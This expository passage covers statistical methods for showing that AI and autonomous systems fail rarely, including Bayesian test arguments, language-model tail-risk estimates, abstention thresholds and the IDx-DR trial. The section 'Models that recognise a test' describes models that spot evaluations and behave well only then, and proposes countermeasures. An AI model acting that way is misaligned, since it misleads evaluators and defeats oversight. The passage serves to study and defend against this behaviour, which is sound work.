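RAND's calculation treats miles driven without failure as the only evidence of safety. Lorenzo Strigini, who helped to develop an alternative, accepts RAND's conclusion when there is no other evidence, in a mailing-list discussion quoted by Derek Jones in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). But engineers usually have other evidence before a car reaches the road, from simulations, checks of its simpler safety functions and the performance of similar designs.

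Bayesian inference can include this evidence. The assessor first states how plausible each possible failure rate is, which is called a prior distribution, and then updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution, and when tests produce few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior the assessor chose.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In its simplest form, the assessor only has to state a confidence t that the failure rate is at most e, a target stricter than the bound p that the tests are meant to support. Of the many prior distributions that fit that statement, the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in p after the tests, so the assessor can't raise that confidence by choosing a convenient shape for the prior.

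For a run of n clean tests, the worst case has only two possible failure rates:

- With probability t, the system's failure rate is exactly e. It only just meets the target, so a clean run counts as little as possible in its favour.
- With probability 1 − t, the rate is a hair above p. The system only just misses the bound, so it has the best possible chance of passing unnoticed.

Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the failure rate is at most p:

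confidence = t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Take e = 0.00001 and p = 0.0001, and suppose that the assessor starts with t = 0.9. After 8,300 clean tests, a system at e would have had a 92% chance of such a run, and a system at p a 44% chance. The two terms are therefore 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 and 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044, and the confidence is 0.828/0.872, or 95%. The number of tests changes a great deal with t:

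| Prior confidence t | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 57,100 |
| 0.5 | about 32,700 |
| 0.7 | about 23,300 |
| 0.9 | about 8,300 |
| 0.95 | none |

The rule of three requires 29,956 tests for the same bound. An assessor with t = 0.5 therefore needs more tests than the classical method requires, and the two methods require the same number at about t = 0.56. They define confidence differently, so this compares only the amount of testing. The last row is correct because anyone who is already 95% confident that the rate is below 0.00001 must be at least as confident that it is below 0.0001.

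Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's problem, imagining a company that aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is 90% confident that the company has succeeded, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it takes 476 million miles.

However, no amount of failure-free driving can support a bound stricter than the company's target. The assessor has not specified how failure rates below the target are distributed, so in the worst case every car that meets the target only just meets it.

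The method is only as reliable as the argument for t. Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest starting with how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults after long use. Success in simulation can then raise the figure. For a car, much of the confidence could come from a separate subsystem that brings it safely to a stop. Such a subsystem can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

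For a deep network on its own, a prior confidence of 0.9 would be hard to defend, because few similar networks have long service records and engineers cannot inspect the design for faults. A faithful explanation of what the network responds to could justify a higher t, and so fewer tests. Without one, engineers have to rely on more testing or a simpler safety function.

### When tests do not resemble use

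All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the operating profile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian detector fails once in 100,000 times by day and once in 500 times at night. If 1% of the tests are at night, its overall failure rate in testing is about 3 in 100,000, which is below a limit of 1 in 10,000. If a taxi company then runs the cars at night 30% of the time, the rate rises to about 6 in 10,000, even though the network hasn't changed. More tests with the original mix of day and night would only make the testers more confident in the lower figure, which is wrong for the taxi company's use.

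Testers can reduce this problem by bounding the failure rate separately for day and night, then combining the bounds, weighting each by how often they expect that condition. This multiplies the work, because each condition needs its own run of tests without failures. It also helps only with conditions that someone has thought to separate.

The tests also need to be independent, so that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Consecutive video frames usually fail this requirement because they are so similar. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 29,956 frames in under 17 minutes. If they all show one street on a sunny afternoon, a network that handles every frame correctly has perhaps shown only that it can cope with those conditions.

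Failures often come in clusters, and Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A system's inputs can drift into a region that it handles badly and stay there for a while, as when a car drives into fog. An early error can also corrupt the software's internal state and make another error more likely.

Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes the claim too optimistic. In some cases, further failure-free tests eventually lower the assessor's confidence, because even an unreliable system can have a very long failure-free run if good results tend to follow good results. As the run gets longer, it increasingly suggests that the tests were all alike and so provides less evidence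 about the system.

This is a worst-case result, and testers can try to limit the loss of confidence. They can spread the tests over different days, places and weather, or count each journey, rather than each frame, as one test. Both methods make independence more plausible but yield far fewer tests from the same amount of recording.

### What the test record leaves out

Even a well-chosen set of tests can mislead if the record omits details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but many logs would record only that it was wrong, not which error it made.

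The missing detail has no effect on the number of tests needed as long as the monitor makes no errors, but it can change that number greatly after a single error. In one example, the monitor makes 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who does not know what kind of mistake it was needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who does know may need about ten trillion.

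Knowing more about the one recorded error can make the assessor less confident in the monitor. The assessor cannot rule out beforehand that a monitor that meets its target makes almost all of its rare errors by missing dangers and hardly ever raises a false alarm. If so, and the recorded error is a false alarm, it is strong evidence that this monitor does not meet its target. The assessor would not have that evidence if the log recorded only that an error occurred.

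If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never raises false alarms, no run of correct decisions can restore confidence after a single false alarm. This case is a bit artificial, since few engineers would expect a classifier never to make a particular kind of error. The thousandfold difference is more worrying because it arises even when the assessor assumes that both kinds of error can occur. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that leaving out detail is not always cautious. When the error types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of errors and using the lowest confidence.

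It can also be hard to tell whether a decision was an error. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the car may have avoided a crash or may have stopped for no reason. Analysts have to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, and the failure count then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### When the model changes

The rule of three applies to tests of a single system, so if developers retrain a network after 20,000 clean tests, they cannot simply run another 9,956 and claim 29,956. A failure during testing creates the same problem, because the developers will want to fix its cause, and the earlier results will then be evidence about the previous version of the system.

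Discarding those results entirely would be wasteful. In a 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to a new version of a car, or to the same car in a new environment. The assessor states how confident they are in some relation between the old and new failure rates, such as the new rate being no higher. The old miles then count as evidence, and how much they count depends on that confidence. For a retrained network, the confidence would have to come from tests that compare the two versions.

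A separate, conventional safety function may also justify treating the failure rate as constant through small updates. If it prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate may hardly change when developers retrain the network. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a retrained network may make new kinds of mistake that the safety function was not designed to catch.

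They also warn against using the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from the software, as evidence of safety. In the 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues had fitted such trends to 51 months of Waymo's road tests and found them useful for planning further tests. But disengagements may also fall because, as the software improves, drivers come to trust it too much and fail to take over when they should.

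### Models that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and fully ran the exhaust controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test 30,000 times would not have revealed the excess emissions.

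Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a language model could acquire something similar in training without anyone intending it. Test questions often look artificial, with invented company names or suspiciously convenient opportunities to misbehave. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Suppose that a model recognises every test and behaves well whenever it classifies a situation as a test. A run of 29,956 clean tests then bounds only how often it fails in situations it classifies as tests. Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't help either, because a clean run is equally likely whether or not the model is safe in real use, so it gives the assessor no reason to change their prior confidence.

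Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building tests from records of real use. They can also remove the clues that give a test away from some tests and compare the results. If the model misbehaves more often without the clues, the earlier estimates of its failure rate were too low. If it doesn't, the testers have some reassurance, but they may have missed some clues.

### Rare answers from language models

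Rare failures matter in language models because so many people use them. If users send a million queries a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the model will produce one harmful answer a day on average. Developers usually test with hundreds or thousands of queries. If 3,000 test queries produced no harmful answers, the rule of three would still allow for a rate of up to 1,000 harmful answers per million queries.

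Chance also enters twice. Users send different queries, and a model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal today and dangerous instructions tomorrow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single answer conceals. They put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safety training, to five fairly small models. They compared one answer per request, with the most probable word chosen at each step, against 10,000 random answers per request:

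| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, so some of the rare cases may be judging errors. Even so, the second column makes it hard to describe Llama-3.1-8B as a model that almost always refuses.

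Generating ten thousand answers to every request would be very expensive for a large model, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a query will produce a particular harmful answer, even when the model nearly always refuses. It calls this the query's elicitation probability. The model would probably pass a single test whether that probability was 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, but 1 in 100 is much more alarming.

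Their forecast depends on how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. For a query with elicitation probability q, they calculate a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

The score rises as q rises. For the riskiest queries, they assume a straight-line relation between the score and the logarithm of the number of queries:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test set, then extend the line to a much larger n.

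They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tested, the share was 72%. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. Theirs were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard bell curve to all the scores.

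A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a safety case, but it is much better than what 900 clean tests can establish on their own. For those tests, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of about 1 in 300 on the failure rate, which would allow up to 300 failures in 90,000 queries. The forecast is more precise because it assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, which the rule of three does not. Jones and colleagues checked this assumption against deployments of up to several hundred thousand queries, but real systems handle billions.

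They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, but real users change what they ask, and attackers do so on purpose. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information.

Angell and colleagues tackled that last problem by estimating the probability of any harmful answer to a given query. Sampling until harmful answers appear would take too long, so they alter the model's internal activity to make such answers common, and sample from this unsafe version instead. They then correct for the alteration by giving each harmful answer a weight:

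weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the original model is a thousand times less likely than the unsafe version to give a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. The average weight over all the samples estimates how often the original model would produce harm. Engineers have long used this technique, called importance sampling, for rare failures in other fields.

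The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 answers without a failure from the original model would support a bound of only 1 in 167. An outside auditor would need access to the model's weights to use the method, which is another argument for the access that Casper and colleagues want.

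The estimates can be too low, and the error is hard to notice. If the original model has an unusual way of causing harm that the unsafe version rarely produces, a few hundred samples will probably miss it. The method therefore finds likely dangers efficiently but doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the failure rate.

In the same experiments, the risk measured for one query was a poor guide to the risk for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without asking it to make the wording deceptive. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who tried only the original question would have thought the model extremely safe on this subject. Estimates for many queries are more useful when combined. The researchers could use those for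 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70% fairly well.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sought provable bounds on the probability of a harmful answer. They treat the possible answers to one prompt as a tree, in which each branch adds a word or part of a word and has a known probability. A program searches the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds the probability of each harmful answer it finds to a running total. This total can never exceed the true probability of harm, because it includes only harmful answers that the program has found.

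In the main experiments, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so it gave a lower bound of zero and upper bounds between 0.038 and 0.284, depending on the prompt and the settings. The tree search proved that a harmful answer was possible in nearly every case, with lower bounds from about one in a million down to almost zero. Several experiments used a crude test that counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list.

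The upper bounds are very high mainly because the researchers allowed each method only about 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces. The bounds imply that this was enough for 11 to 95 answers. The tree search gives no upper bound, so it can prove that a model is capable of harm but not that harm is rare. To show that a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt at most once in 1,000 times, testers would still need about 3,000 harmless answers, and the result would apply only to that wording.

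## Setting thresholds for correct answers and for how often the system answers

Before testers can show that a failure rate is below a bound, somebody has to choose the bound and decide what counts as a failure. A system that may abstain needs two thresholds, a minimum correct-response rate and a minimum answer rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with two hypothetical language models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%) but also far fewer right ones (4.95% against 72%). These rates don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most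 confident about.

### Different errors need different thresholds

For a system that screens people for a disease, a single correct-response rate hides too much. Developers usually report three measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the disease.

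(Engineers who work on object detection usually call sensitivity "recall", the term ONR uses.)

Precision depends on both the system and how common the disease is. If a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, it flags 90 people who have it and 90 who don't, so its precision is 50%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the disease, the same system flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, and its precision falls to 8%. Overall accuracy is a poor threshold because a program that cleared everyone in that second population would be right 99% of the time.

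Most classifiers produce a score, and developers choose the cut-off above which the system flags a case. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Developers can easily meet a minimum for one by letting the other fall, so both need a minimum. Which minimum is stricter should depend on the harm each error does. In eye screening, for example, sensitivity should have the stricter minimum because a missed case can lead to a patient losing their sight, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment.

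### Why the average is not enough

A system that finds 17 of 20 tumours has a measured sensitivity of 85%. But a system whose true sensitivity is only 80% has a 41% chance of doing at least that well on 20 tumours. If measured sensitivity only had to reach 85%, developers would benefit from running small tests, where luck matters most.

The usual remedy is to require the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval to exceed the threshold. A system that finds 18 of 20 tumours has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its interval runs from 68% to 99%, so it fails a threshold of 85%. A system that finds 1,800 of 2,000 has the same measured sensitivity but passes, because its lower limit is about 88.6%. For an error rate, the upper limit must be below the threshold.

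An average can also hide poor results for one group, as in the example of the asthma patients. Suppose that a system finds 92% of the tumours in 900 women without breast implants and 72% of those in 100 women with them. Its overall sensitivity of 90% looks fine, but the figure for women with implants is poor and uncertain, with an interval from about 62% to 81%. Testers should therefore report separate figures for each group whose results might plausibly differ, and include enough cases from each to make those figures informative. They should name the groups in advance, because anyone who checks dozens of groups afterwards will find some that look bad by chance.

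### Working back from a tolerable accident rate

A threshold such as 85% can look arbitrary unless someone connects it to the harm it is supposed to prevent. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) start from a target for the whole system and work back to the network. They search systematically for hazards and draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The probabilities in the tree show how often each component may fail. As the target, they suggest that the system be at least as safe as human performance or an equivalent system without AI. They present this as the most practical approach for now, and doubt that anyone can give definitive answers while the technology changes so fast.

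An invented example shows the arithmetic. A company will tolerate at most one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving. Its cars meet a pedestrian in their path once every 100 hours, and a separate backup, perhaps a radar that triggers the brakes, catches 99% of the pedestrians whom the network misses. The network's allowed miss rate is then:

allowed miss rate = tolerated collisions per hour / (pedestrians met per hour × share of misses that the backup fails to catch)

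= 0.0000001 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.001

In 10 million hours, the cars meet 100,000 pedestrians. If the network misses one in 1,000, that makes 100 misses, and a backup that catches 99% of them fails once. If the backup catches only 90%, the network may miss only one pedestrian in 10,000 to keep the same result, and the company needs about ten times as many tests without a miss to show that it meets this limit. In a city where the cars meet a pedestrian every hour, the network may miss only one in 100,000, even with the better backup.

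The weakest number in this calculation is probably the backup's 99%. It has to hold for the pedestrians the network misses, who are likely to be harder to detect than most. A radar might detect 99% of all pedestrians but far fewer in rain heavy enough to make the camera fail too. The backup's success rate is also hard to measure, because a good network produces few misses to test it on. To show that the backup fails on no more than 1% of misses, the company would need about 300 misses, all of them caught by the backup. At one miss per 1,000 pedestrians and one pedestrian per 100 hours, that would take 30 million hours of ordinary driving. In practice, engineers would have to stage or simulate the encounters and argue that they resemble real ones.

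The company also has to define a miss. Dong and colleagues measure reliability as the probability that a network misclassifies a random input from the operating profile. For a camera, one input may be a single frame, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian in one frame usually has many more frames in which to do so. The allowance of one in 1,000 applies to whole encounters, so a miss here means that the network has not detected the pedestrian by the last moment the car could stop.

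False alarms also need a limit, calculated in a similar way, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Without that limit, developers could meet the required miss rate by making the car brake for almost anything.

### The IDx-DR trial

The best-known medical example of thresholds set in advance is the trial of IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*), a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2017 the trial enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care sites who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of the eye disease (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). The system was meant to work without a specialist, so existing staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training.

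IDx-DR first checked the quality of four photographs, two of each eye. If they were too poor, the operator retook them up to three times, then widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. The system then reported whether it had detected more than mild disease, or that the images were still not good enough. For the reference diagnosis, professional photographers took wider images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote.

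IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial, and the researchers designed it with input from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the company from accessing the software or the results until the data were final. The researchers also fixed their hypotheses in advance. To succeed, they had to reject both the hypothesis that sensitivity was below 75% and the hypothesis that specificity was below 77.5%. They also set higher goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

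| Measure | Hypothesis to reject | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | below 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | below 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Answer rate | not part of the test for success | not part of the test for success | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals, which is true of the averages. The lower limit for specificity is also above its goal, but the lower limit for sensitivity is 81.8%, which is well above 75% but below the goal of 85%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the system finds at least four in five cases, but only suggestive evidence that it finds 85%. An assessor who needed strong evidence of 85% would have to ask for a larger trial.

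The missed cases were mostly the less dangerous ones. The system missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, but it caught 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. Its sensitivity of 87% also compares well with that of doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. But the system did much worse than in the laboratory, where a nearly identical version had reached 97% on a stored set of images. Those photographs were probably better, and the reference diagnosis came from the same pictures that the system saw. A developer who had set a threshold of 90% and tested only in the laboratory would have passed the system.

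Partway through the study, the researchers recruited extra high-risk patients to get enough cases of disease, which tends to raise precision. Of the 500 patients in the analysis who were not recruited this way, 97 had more than mild disease. At the reported sensitivity and specificity, about 69% of positive results in such a group would be correct.

The high answer rate depended on repeated attempts. Only about 65% of participants got a usable set of photographs the first time, and nearly a quarter needed the eye drops. Of the 852 people with a complete reference diagnosis, 33 still got no answer, and 10 of those had more than mild disease. The reported sensitivity excludes those 10. A clinic that sent all 33 to a specialist would lose only time, but if it sent them home, its sensitivity would be 173 out of 208, or 83%.

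A further 40 participants lacked a complete reference diagnosis. The researchers tested how much this could matter by assuming the system was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, but both lower limits stayed above the minimum. This is good practice for any safety case with missing data, because it calculates the worst effect the missing data could have instead of relying on an argument about why they are missing.

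The FDA authorised the system in 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI diagnostic system in any field of medicine to work without a clinician interpreting the image.

### From Chow's rule to guaranteed error rates

IDx-DR abstained when the photographs were poor. A system can also abstain when it has a clear input and is unsure of the answer. In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine for reading printed characters should decline to read one. If a wrong answer costs e, abstaining costs d, and the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, then answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)e. The machine should answer when this is less than d, that is, when:

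p > 1 − d/e

If a mistake is ten times as bad as asking a person, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Chow's rule is optimal if the costs and probabilities are correct, but for a deep network they rarely are. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) points out that the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver is hard to quantify. A network's scores also look like probabilities but may not be accurate. The paper's method avoids both problems because the user sets a maximum error rate instead of costs, and the scores only have to rank cases by certainty.

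The method takes a trained network and a set of labelled cases that it has not seen before, and searches for a cut-off:

1. Sort the cases by the network's confidence, which can simply be its highest score for any answer.
2. Choose a cut-off in the middle and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate for such cases.
4. If the limit is below the target, lower the cut-off so that the system answers more often. If not, raise it. Then repeat, halving the range each time.

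For k errors among n answered cases, the upper limit b is the solution of:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n, and δ is the permitted chance that the limit is wrong. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, which is the basis of the rule of three. Each extra cut-off tried adds another chance of getting a wrong limit, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number they try, about 13 for 5,000 cases.

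They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was wrong 6.5% of the time when it answered everything. They allowed a one in 1,000 chance that any guarantee would fail:

| Guaranteed maximum error | Error on new images | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
| 4% | 3.80% | 93.2% |
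| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| 6% | 5.72% | 97.8% |

The error rate stayed within the guaranteed maximum every time. Lowering that maximum from 2% to 1% meant the system no longer answered for about 6% of the images, which is reasonable if people can handle them.

Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, produce a list of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled scans. It records the score the system gave the correct diagnosis for each scan, sorts the 99 scores from best to worst and notes the 90th. For a new scan, the system lists every diagnosis that scores at least as well as the 90th. If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, its correct diagnosis's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so the list contains the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time.

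The system can then answer when the list contains a single diagnosis and abstain otherwise. But the guarantee is easy to misread, because it covers all the lists together and not the answers the system gives. Among 1,000 scans, about 100 lists may leave out the correct diagnosis. If 400 scans have a single diagnosis and all of those 100 lists are among them, a quarter of the system's answers are wrong. For a safety threshold, it is better to bound the error rate among the answers directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does this for language models by choosing the most permissive cut-off at which an upper confidence limit on that error rate still meets the target.

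All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the labelled ones. A network can assign very high confidence to an input unlike any it was trained on, so the cut-off cannot replace a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The guarantees are also averages, so a system guaranteed to err on at most 1% of cases may make nearly all its errors on one disease or one group of patients.

### What happens to the cases passed on

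When a system abstains, somebody else has to decide, and they make mistakes too. Imagine a hospital whose system gets 3% of scans wrong when it answers everything. Its managers consider two cut-offs:

| Share the system answers | System's error rate on those | People's error rate on the rest | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | none passed on | 3% |
| 90% | 1% | 12% | 0.9% + 1.2% = 2.1% |
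| 80% | 0.7% | 10% | 0.56% + 2.0% = 2.56% |

When the system answers 80% of scans, it makes the fewest mistakes, but the hospital as a whole makes more than it would if the system answered 90%. The least certain 10% of scans account for 2.1 of the system's 3 percentage points of error, so it gets 21% of them wrong. People get 12% of them wrong, so passing these scans to people reduces the hospital's errors. On the next 10%, the system is wrong 3.4% of the time and people 8%, so passing those on adds errors.

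The example suggests a version of Chow's rule for safety: a system should abstain when the people or the backup would do better on that case, even if they would still do poorly. If people got more than 21% of the scans the system was least certain about wrong, perhaps because they were tired or had too many to read, the hospital would do better to let the system answer everything.

Hospitals therefore need to measure how well people read the scans that the system refers to them. Their error rate on ordinary scans is a poor guide, because the system refers the hard ones.

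### Language models that decline to answer

Language models often give a confident wrong answer when they should say that they don't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute much of this to how developers score the models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that guesses can only raise its score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of this work, examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

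Kalai and colleagues propose to deduct points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds:

t = L / (1 + L)

This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. This is Chow's rule again, with the penalties written into the instructions.

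A test of this idea used four leading models of late 2025 and 4,326 factual questions. It also included a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard cut wrong answers, but it also lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so it looked harmful under ordinary scoring. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised the same model's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it helped the other three as well. Stating the penalty does make a model more cautious, but these models were not nearly cautious enough when the penalty was higher. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored better by abstaining from every question.

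Developers can make a model abstain without changing it, by withholding its answer when a separate estimate of confidence is too low, or they can train it to decline. Training seemed to work better, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same answer rate, on three models and three sets of questions, to find out why. At a fixed answer rate, a method can reduce errors only by improving the model's answers or by better choosing which ones to withhold. Training improved the answers but not the choice of which to withhold. About 84% of the questions the trained models declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with almost 85% for a good separate estimate of confidence.

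Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and used a separate confidence estimate, outside the model, to set the cut-off for answering. On average, this approach's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than that of TruthRL, the strongest of the three abstention training methods they tested, but it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the separate estimate had to be refitted to the newly trained model.

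The outside cut-off also helps assurance because developers can adjust it without retraining the model. If an operator finds that its backup catches 90% of errors rather than 99%, it can raise the cut-off and recalculate the error rate from stored test results, because the model's answers have not changed. If the model had instead been trained to abstain, the operator would have to retrain it and repeat the tests, and even that might not work. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's answer rate hardly moved when they changed the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite, that adjusting this reward directly controls the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a single model that learned to follow different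 confidence targets stated in its instructions. If this holds more widely, trained abstention will be much easier to adjust, though testers would still have to check the error rate at every target the operator means to use.

### Who goes without an answer

One objection to abstention is that it can widen the gap between groups while the overall figures improve. Suppose a system serves 900 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority. When it answers everyone, it is wrong about 5% of the majority and 10% of the minority. With a cut-off, it answers 95% of the majority with 1% errors, and 60% of the minority with 9% errors. The overall error rate among its answers falls from 5.5% to 1.5%, but the minority's error rate rises from twice the majority's to nine times the majority's, and 40% of the minority now have to wait for a person to answer.

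A network can learn a pattern that holds for most people but fails for some. It then gives wrong answers about those people with high confidence, and a confidence cut-off doesn't catch these errors because it removes only low-confidence answers.

The IDx-DR trial gives some reason to look for such gaps in answer rates. The analysis left out 73 of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, either because the system gave no answer or because the reference diagnosis was incomplete. It left out 12.8% of the Black participants and 6.1% of the white ones. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of these two groups, chance alone would produce a gap this large only once or twice in 1,000 such trials. The gap was larger for clouded lenses. The analysis left out 29% of people whose lenses were cloudy or impossible to grade, against 5% of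 everyone else. The published counts combine the two reasons for leaving people out, so the system may not be responsible for the racial gap. Either way, a single answer rate of 96% would not have shown that gap.

The objection is strong against a single overall cut-off, but it does not justify making the system answer everyone, because in the example the minority's error rate was even higher without abstention. It is better to set a minimum answer rate and a maximum error rate for each group, and to make sure that people who get no answer from the system promptly get one from somebody else.

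### Right once and right every time

Thresholds usually apply to a single attempt at each test question, which can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model attempted every question six times. From these attempts, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

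| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on a single try and by almost 30 points when every try must be correct. Even a small error rate quickly lowers the chance of being right every time. If a model answers a question correctly on five of six tries, and four of those tries are picked at random, the chance that all four are correct is one in three.

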